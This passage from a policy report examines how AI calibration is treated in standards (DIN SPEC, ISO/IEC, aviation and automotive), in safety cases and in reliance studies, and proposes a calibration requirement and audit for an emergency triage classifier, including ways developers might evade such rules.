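In the first case the share lies within the stated range, as it should. In the second it is far below that range because of the kind of prevalence shift described earlier. Such a shift leaves the ROC curve unchanged, so an evaluator who followed the annex exactly would draw the curve, report the AUROC and miss the difference.

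Much of the document would still help anyone testing calibration. Developers must not use any information from the test set to adjust a model's settings. They should also make sure that no person appears in both the training and the test data. Otherwise, in the document's example, a system meant to tell native from non-native Spanish speakers might learn to recognise individual voices instead. The document also warns that cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest, doesn't assess the final model, because they usually retrain it on all the data. A developer that averages the ECE over five such runs has therefore not tested the system it is about to release. Anyone who makes a performance claim must also take account of the number and distribution of test cases.

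ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, which will replace the old document, became a Draft International Standard on 29 May 2026. It has a wider scope and will be a full standard. ISO/IEC lists it in the enquiry phase, during which national standards bodies vote and can comment on its choice of metrics. For calibration, this is a better opportunity than TS 25223 in one respect, because companies with no special interest in uncertainty will also use the new standard.

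### Robustness and functional safety

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, which is roughly how well they keep working when their inputs change. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) gives an overview of existing methods. Part 2, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2023), covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has a certain property. Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft on which voting closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

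A robust system can be badly calibrated. Engineers might prove that a small amount of noise never changes the retinal system's diagnosis, but the proof would cover wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. If the system states 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time, noise would leave that gap in place. A statistical robustness test could miss a gap that blur creates. If blur lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%, the test will record the drop, but testers won't learn whether the stated confidence fell too unless they measure it.

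Functional safety covers equipment that must respond correctly to keep people safe, such as a guard that stops a machine when someone gets too close. ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI in such equipment, TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted as *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It describes problems and possible solutions. None of its clause titles include "calibration" or "uncertainty", but it discusses ways to detect when a system should switch away from its AI component. An engineer might base such a switch on stated confidence, for example by accepting the AI's output only at 99% or above. If those outputs are wrong 5% of the time instead of 1%, the machine will act on five times as many errors as the engineer planned for.

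The TS 22440 series covers functional safety and AI systems. According to DIN's *Functional safety and AI systems*, Part 1 sets requirements on methods, processes and designs, and is meant to be used with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, and a further part gives examples. IEC's proposal on uncertainty lists TR 5469, TS 22440 and the 24029 series among related documents, and states that none of them considers uncertainty quantification in detail. The proposal's supporters had an interest in finding a gap, and TS 22440 was at an early stage when they wrote the proposal. But the division of work fits their account, because ISO/IEC has given TS 25223 to the same joint group of AI and functional safety experts that is writing TS 22440. The group could leave calibration to TS 25223 and refer to it in TS 22440, but the safety requirements would then have to wait for the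 slower of the two documents.

### Aviation, road vehicles and the NIST framework

Aviation has long had the kind of objective criterion that calibration lacks. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviews 217 papers and the main safety standards for aircraft and cars. One of those standards, DO-178C for aircraft software, includes a test that covers every condition contributing to a decision. If a program sounds an alarm when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up, testers have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. An inspector can count the conditions and see whether any test is missing.

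This doesn't carry over to a neural network. A network's behaviour comes from numbers it learned from data, and its program code may contain hardly any conditions, so a few test images could cover all of them without showing the inspector whether a score of 80% is right. Tambon and colleagues found that no standard released by 2021 dealt specifically with certifying machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had published a concept paper with guidance for "level 1" applications, in which AI assists a person. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had proposed judging software by three general properties: that its makers specified the right behaviour, that it does what they specified, and that anything extra in it does no harm. Tambon and colleagues point out that this is hard to enforce without a clear checklist. For a calibration claim, an inspector would have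 to decide from first principles whether an ECE of 0.03 is the right behaviour to specify.

For road vehicles, the older functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. A vision system that works as designed but labels a lorry as open sky with 95% confidence has not malfunctioned. ISO's standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" covers such cases, but Tambon and colleagues found that the version they reviewed offered no strict criteria for problems such as uncertainty or unfamiliar inputs. ISO later published a specification on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024).

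The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so it sets no limit on calibration error. It calls for performance tests with measures of uncertainty, which is most naturally read as asking testers to state how precise their own results are. A developer could do that by reporting an accuracy of 92%, give or take two points, without checking any of the system's confidence scores.

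### Safety cases

Where a standard has no suitable pass mark, a developer can argue for one in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates of safety cases for autonomous systems that use machine learning, working for Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. They note that many safety rules require conformity with detailed standards, but that the trend for new technology is to set high-level objectives and let developers decide how to show they have met them.

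Their templates use three elements: claims, arguments and evidence. A top-level claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the author breaks it down until evidence can support or refute each part. For the retinal system, the steps might be:

1. Start with the claim that doctors can rely on the percentage on the screen.
2. Make it precise: the ECE is at most 0.03 for the declared population.
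3. Split it into the same claim for each age group and each clinic, if the doctors need it to hold there too.
4. Attach the evidence, such as a test on 5,000 scans from each group.
5. Justify each step with a "side claim", for example that an error of 0.03 is too small to change anyone's treatment.

The fifth step is the most valuable, because a test report can leave it out. Bloomfield and colleagues require the author to show that the precise requirements are well defined, complete and valid, so that meeting them establishes the original claim. A program that gives every patient the average risk would pass the test in the second step but fail a properly written side claim, because a doctor can't use one percentage for everyone to decide whom to treat.

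The author must also look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a hospital's finding that only half of the patients with a score of 80% had the disease. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, the developer might have used some of the test scans in training, or the three specialists might all apply an outdated definition. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops in which outside experts looked for defeaters, and they suggest building a "counter case" that tries to refute the claim.

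This separates two kinds of doubt that are easily confused when confidence is given as 95%. The retinal test has at most a 5% chance of passing a system that exceeds the tolerance, but that figure covers only sampling error. It doesn't account for the chance that the specialists' definition is wrong. The templates add doubts of this second kind explicitly and then combine them with the first. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that how to combine them is still a research topic, and that in many situations people will simply judge the remaining doubt small enough and call their confidence "adequate". Whether confidence is adequate is a matter of judgement, unlike a measured ECE, so two assessors could disagree about it.

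The templates' appendices cover several ways to measure a model's confidence, including conformal prediction. They also plot the calibration of confidence values and the share of predictions that count as uncertain at a given threshold. Both plots matter when a safety requirement sets a fixed threshold, such as "the vehicle shall act only on detections with at least 90% confidence". If the detector is well calibrated, at most about 10% of the detections it acts on are wrong. If it is overconfident, the figure could be 30%, and the vehicle would still meet the requirement. Retraining could also change the error rate above the threshold even if the threshold stays the same. A fixed threshold is therefore not enough as a safety requirement when confidence is poorly calibrated. The requirement would have to limit both the share of accepted detections that are wrong and the share of detections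 the vehicle ignores, because a vehicle could meet the first limit by ignoring almost everything.

### The documents compared

| Document | Force | Names calibration | Metric | Limit on calibration error | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Voluntary requirements and recommendations | Yes, in its own clause | Several examples in an informative annex | None for safety functions | Developer, customer or outside body |
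| DIN SPEC 92006 | Voluntary requirements for test tools | Not in any clause title | Left to each tool | None for models | Toolmaker, customer or outside body |
| ISO/IEC TS 25223 | In preparation | Not in its scope or proposed outline | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Voluntary requirements and recommendations | No | Accuracy, AUROC and others, none for calibration | None | Developer, customer or outside body |
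| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Overview, voluntary methods and one draft | Not in its scope | Measures of robustness | Outside its scope | Developer, customer or outside body |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Description only | Not in any clause title | Discusses the choice of metrics | None, as a report sets no requirements | No one |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements, guidance and examples | Not in its scope | Uncertainty not treated in detail, according to IEC's proposal | Outside its scope | Depends on the functional safety standard used with it |
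| Safety case templates (2021) | None of their own | Yes, in an appendix | Calibration plot | Author of each case must justify one | Customer or regulator who receives the case |

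## How a calibration requirement could be written and audited

None of the AI laws and standards described so far combines a duty to test calibration with a limit on calibration error, so a regulator who wanted both would have to write the rule. The case for such a rule assumes that people and software act on stated confidence, that miscalibration causes harm that accuracy rules miss, that developers can test for it at an acceptable cost, and that the test results remain informative once the system is in use.

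### Whether people act on stated confidence

Software acts on confidence figures by design. A program that sends every answer with confidence below 90% to a reviewer will do so whether or not the figure is right. People are less predictable, but confidence figures influence them too. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants who saw an AI's confidence level relied on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

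Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied what happens when the figures mislead. Each of their 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the claim was right. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every version of the experiment. In the first ten of 50 rounds, participants accepted 62% of the wrong answers from an overconfident AI and 48% of those from a "standard" one. (The standard AI wasn't calibrated either. With the published settings, its answers at 70% confidence were almost always right. The experiment therefore shows the effect of raising the figures, not the effect of miscalibration as such.)

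The same experiment provides the best argument against a mandate, because people learned to correct for the AI's miscalibrated confidence figures. In the last ten rounds, they accepted only 19% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, compared with 18% of the standard AI's. Li and Steyvers point out that if people can do this, designers could release less well calibrated systems without making decisions worse. The white blood cell experiment described earlier raises a similar doubt about a mandate, because overcautious probabilities improved the novices' own calibration.

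But Li and Steyvers told participants after every round whether they had judged correctly. A nurse who sends a patient to the waiting room may never find out, and software with a fixed threshold doesn't learn at all. Their AI also kept the same pattern throughout, whereas a real provider can change it overnight with an update. Even with feedback and a stable pattern, 44% of participants never got much better than guessing when higher confidence meant lower accuracy, as it did for some language models in the study of teenagers' answers.

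People can make bad decisions even when they have accurate figures. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. They would have done much better by always agreeing with it. The study's statistics imply only about 27 participants, and it did not test confidence in single answers. A rule about percentages would also not address how prose affects trust. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations made users more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

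### Harm that an accuracy rule misses

A rule about accuracy would treat Systems B and C, from the first section, alike, because they give the same answers and are both right 70% of the time. Suppose a hospital accepts any answer given with at least 80% confidence. It would accept half of System B's answers, of which 10% are wrong, and all of System C's, of which 30% are wrong.

There is less evidence of injuries. The experiments on reliance counted wrong judgments, and the sepsis studies measured how well scores matched outcomes in different hospitals. Neither shows how many patients a wrong percentage has harmed.

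Where a system's threshold is fixed by design, a direct limit on harmful errors, such as a cap on the share of urgent patients sent to the waiting room, is simpler and better than a calibration requirement. Calibrated probabilities are useful where hospitals need to choose their own thresholds. The four health systems in the sepsis study needed very different alert thresholds, and no developer could have certified the error rate at every threshold a hospital might choose.

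### What a test costs and how long it lasts

The retinal test takes 15,000 readings. At five minutes each, that is 1,250 hours of work, or $187,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. That cost would hardly matter to a large company but could stop a small one from entering the market.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) says in its 2024 report on AI accountability, in the chapter *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness*, that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed. A confidence percentage shown to users is arguably such a claim. But the NTIA considers it impractical to require certification for all AI, and reports concerns that mandatory certification before release would favour established companies.

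A regulator could meet much of this objection by limiting the requirement to listed uses in which people or software act on a probability. Vendors could also share labels when the correct answer doesn't depend on the system's output, as with the retinal scans. Five vendors using the same 5,000 scans would pay under $38,000 each. A general-purpose chatbot has no single population of questions, so a mandate could cover only a declared use of such a model.

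The last premise is the weakest. The calibration of the systems described earlier often worsened several-fold on unfamiliar tasks, and NTIA quotes a comment that audits before deployment "are not sufficient" because they may miss how a system behaves afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that an audit of a frontier AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes stating the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdrawing the conclusion when those conditions change. This is realistic for a classifier that stays unchanged in the same hospitals for a year. If a provider updates its chatbot every few weeks, the result might no longer hold by the time the answers have been labelled.

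### Four ways to write the rule

| Design | Catches | Misses | Incentive for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of test results | Large errors, if buyers read the figures | Bad systems whose buyers don't | Choose an easy population, or state no confidence |
| Pass mark before release | Errors beyond the tolerance at release | Drift and later updates | Declare a narrow population and tune to the mark |
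| Pre-release test with monitoring | Drift as well, after a delay | Harm during the delay, and cases nobody labels | Label few cases, or lower confidence instead of fixing accuracy |
| Limit on errors among high-confidence outputs | Confident mistakes | Underconfidence, and all errors at lower confidence | Stay just below the threshold |

Disclosure is the cheapest requirement, and it doesn't require the regulator to choose a tolerance for calibration error. But it depends on buyers using the results, and the hospitals that first adopted the Epic sepsis model didn't wait for outside tests. If every developer had to measure calibration the same way, buyers could at least compare products.

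Checking a limit on high-confidence errors takes far fewer labels than testing calibration across the whole range of confidence levels. Suppose at most 5% of outputs with a stated confidence of 95% or more may be wrong. An assessor who labels 500 such outputs and allows up to 16 errors has less than a 5% chance of approving a system that breaks the rule, and a system with a true error rate of 2% passes about 97% of the time. But a developer could avoid the rule by capping every score at 94%, so the rule would also have to require a minimum share of outputs with a stated confidence of 95% or more.

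A developer could get around all four designs by replacing "80%" with "probably", which leaves no percentage to test. An assessor could treat "probably" as its own confidence level and report how often answers marked with it are right. If 55% of those answers are right on one subject and 95% on another, buyers will know that the word is not very informative. The regulator could instead require a number for the listed uses.

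Developers could also meet a calibration requirement by having the system refuse hard questions. Suppose a system answers 700 easy questions with 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time, and answers 300 hard ones with 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.06, double a tolerance of 0.03. The developer could remove the error by lowering the system's confidence on hard questions to 70%. Or it could have the system refuse 200 of the hard questions, which would cut the ECE to 0.025 but deprive users of 140 right answers. Requiring systems to answer a minimum share of questions would rule out the second option.

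A pre-release test with monitoring is the best of the four options when different users apply the same probability in different ways, provided that someone can label cases after release. The high-confidence limit suits software that acts automatically above one threshold. Disclosure is the most a regulator could reasonably ask for when nobody can yet justify a tolerance.

### A clause for a triage classifier

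Suppose a program reads the age, symptoms and vital signs of patients arriving at an emergency department and shows the nurse the chance that each patient needs urgent care. A requirement for the program might read as follows (all figures are invented).

1. The requirement covers the percentage on the nurse's screen, which is always 2%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 90%.
2. A patient is urgent if at least two of three emergency physicians, reading the record of the visit without the percentage, judge that the patient needed a doctor within 30 minutes.
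3. The declared population is adults arriving at eight named emergency departments, at any hour and in any season.
4. The true share of urgent patients must be within 2 points of the stated figure at 2%, within 4 points at 10% and 90%, and within 6 points at 30% and 60%.
5. A system that exceeds the tolerance at any level must have at most a 5% chance of passing the test.
6. Approval ends after twelve months. It ends sooner if the provider changes the model or the displayed percentages, or if the departments change the information they record at arrival or their definition of urgent.

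Two further conditions keep a program from evading the requirement. It must give a percentage to at least 97% of arrivals, and it must give either 2% or 90% to at least half of all arrivals. The second condition excludes a program that gives everyone a figure near the average.

With only five possible percentages, the assessor can test each one separately. The tolerance is tightest at 2% because nurses will send patients given that figure to the waiting room.

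### The audit, step by step

The provider first gives the assessor a frozen version of the program. The assessor runs it on the past year's arrivals at the eight departments, using records that the provider has never had. At 150 arrivals per department per day, that is about 438,000 visits, which cover every season. The program wasn't in use at the time, so it can't have influenced what the staff did or wrote.

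The assessor keeps one visit per patient and checks the two anti-evasion conditions, which she can do without labels. She then draws 1,000 patients at random from each score level. If only 4% of patients get a score of 90%, a simple random sample would need about 25,000 patients to include 1,000 with that score. Sampling by score level reduces the whole test to 5,000 patients and 15,000 readings.

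She sets the pass ranges before anyone reads a record. The table shows them with a set of made-up results.

| Stated chance | Allowed true rate | Urgent patients per 1,000 needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Up to 4% | 0 to 29 | 23, pass |
| 10% | 6% to 14% | 74 to 121 | 108, pass |
| 30% | 24% to 36% | 263 to 334 | 318, pass |
| 60% | 54% to 66% | 567 to 634 | 641, fail |
| 90% | 86% to 94% | 879 to 926 | 889, pass |

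The program fails at 60%, although the measured rate of 64.1% is within the allowed range. If the true rate were 66%, a result of 641 or lower would occur in about 11% of samples, so the data don't rule out an excessive error at the required level of confidence. A perfectly calibrated program would pass all five tests about 91% of the time.

The provider could change the displayed figure from 60% to 64%. The other levels would stay the same, so the assessor would need 1,000 new patients only for the changed level. If the provider changed nothing and tried again, the assessor would have to use a stricter pass range, as with any repeated audit.

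Labelling errors matter most at the 2% level. If the physicians wrongly label 1% of the non-urgent patients as urgent, the urgent rate at that level will appear to be about 3% even for a perfectly calibrated program, and the program will fail the test there about half the time. A second panel should therefore recheck the labels at that level.

The tolerance may be too lax. If 55% of arrivals, or about 240,000 patients a year, get a score of 2%, a true rate of 4% would mean 4,800 more urgent patients among them than the scores predict. Lowering the limit to 3% would require about 3,300 labelled patients with that score instead of 1,000. Clinicians would have to decide whether the added safety was worth the extra labelling.

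Approval covers the region as a whole. About 125 patients per level from each department are too few for the assessor to verify the program's calibration in any single department. A department with unusual patients would need its own sample.

After release, the departments could have a physician label 100 patients a week from the 2% level. A running total like the one described earlier, set to give a false alarm about every two years, would detect a doubling of the urgent rate after about four weeks. The departments could also track the share of arrivals at each level, which needs no labels. But nurses now see the percentages, and a nurse who sees 90% may write a more alarming note, which could influence the physician who reads it later.

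### Who tests, and with what access

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier AI companies. They focus on safety and security, not calibration, but the risks they want auditors to cover include a system with "an unreliable performance profile".

| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, including the raw scores behind token probabilities | $300,000 to $600,000 |
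| 2 | Months at least | Partial access to internals, test logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to models, extensive monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Hardware checks and short-notice inspections as well | Several million dollars a year |

A January 2026 paper recommended Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It described Levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

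A calibration test needs little access by these standards. The assessor has to run the frozen system on her own cases and see its confidence, and Level 1 allows both. Level 1 would also give her token probabilities, which aren't available from some commercial models, but auditors at this level largely rely on what the company tells them about anything they can't see. At Level 2, they check that the tested model is the one in use, which matters because a small change in settings can alter every score. For the triage program, the assessor could easily check this by sending 200 of the old records to the live system and comparing its percentages with those from the tested system.

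The assessor also has to control the test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and register them in advance, and companies to promise not to keep the test questions or train on them. They recommend that certificates name the model version and configuration they cover, and that approval lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on what counts as material for AI. For calibration, a set tolerance makes this easier to decide, since a change is material if it could push the error over the limit.

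An auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but even then an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit and audit firms not to depend on one client. Other industries often set that limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. They also call for payment arrangements that don't make auditors financially dependent on the company they audit. For the triage program, the eight departments could pay the assessor jointly and recover the cost from the vendor whatever the result.

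Developers can already buy a calibration test. The website of Berlin's Charité hospital lists Fraunhofer HHI's *Uncertainty Quantification Analysis*, a service for AI in clinical and other high-stakes settings. The customer supplies a trained model and a representative test dataset, and the institute returns a report with reliability diagrams, calibration metrics and, where needed, advice on recalibration. The institute prices each case individually and does not set a passing score.

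The service would help a developer prepare for the triage audit, but it couldn't replace the audit. The customer chooses the test cases and could pick easy ones or ones it has already used for tuning. The tester also advises on repairs, whereas Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting. Fraunhofer HHI offers to work without correct labels and lists ECE among its methods for doing so. But ECE requires correct labels, so the ECE figure would have to come from artificial cases with known answers and might not apply to real patients.

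### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which includes testing and auditing among five principles for legislation. Government agencies or third parties they license would test frontier models, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and "other key national security risks", a list that does not mention calibration.

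OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, notes that the essay specifies no government role or means of enforcement, so it isn't a proposal for mandatory outside testing.

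The essay does refer to a measure related to calibration. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, reports that it uses perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The exponent is the average logarithmic score. Like the Brier score, it mixes calibration with resolution, so a more capable model can improve its perplexity while remaining overconfident. Perplexity also measures predictions of the next token, not whether a finished answer is correct. A limit on perplexity would therefore reveal little about whether a doctor can trust a stated 90%.

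A testing system built for catastrophic risks could still make calibration audits easier. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they have funding and enough access to models. These evaluators could also run calibration tests if a law required it. Passing those tests would not necessarily protect a company in court. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies that comply with AI legislation should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under that principle, a patient left in the waiting room with a score of 2% could still sue the vendor of an approved triage program.
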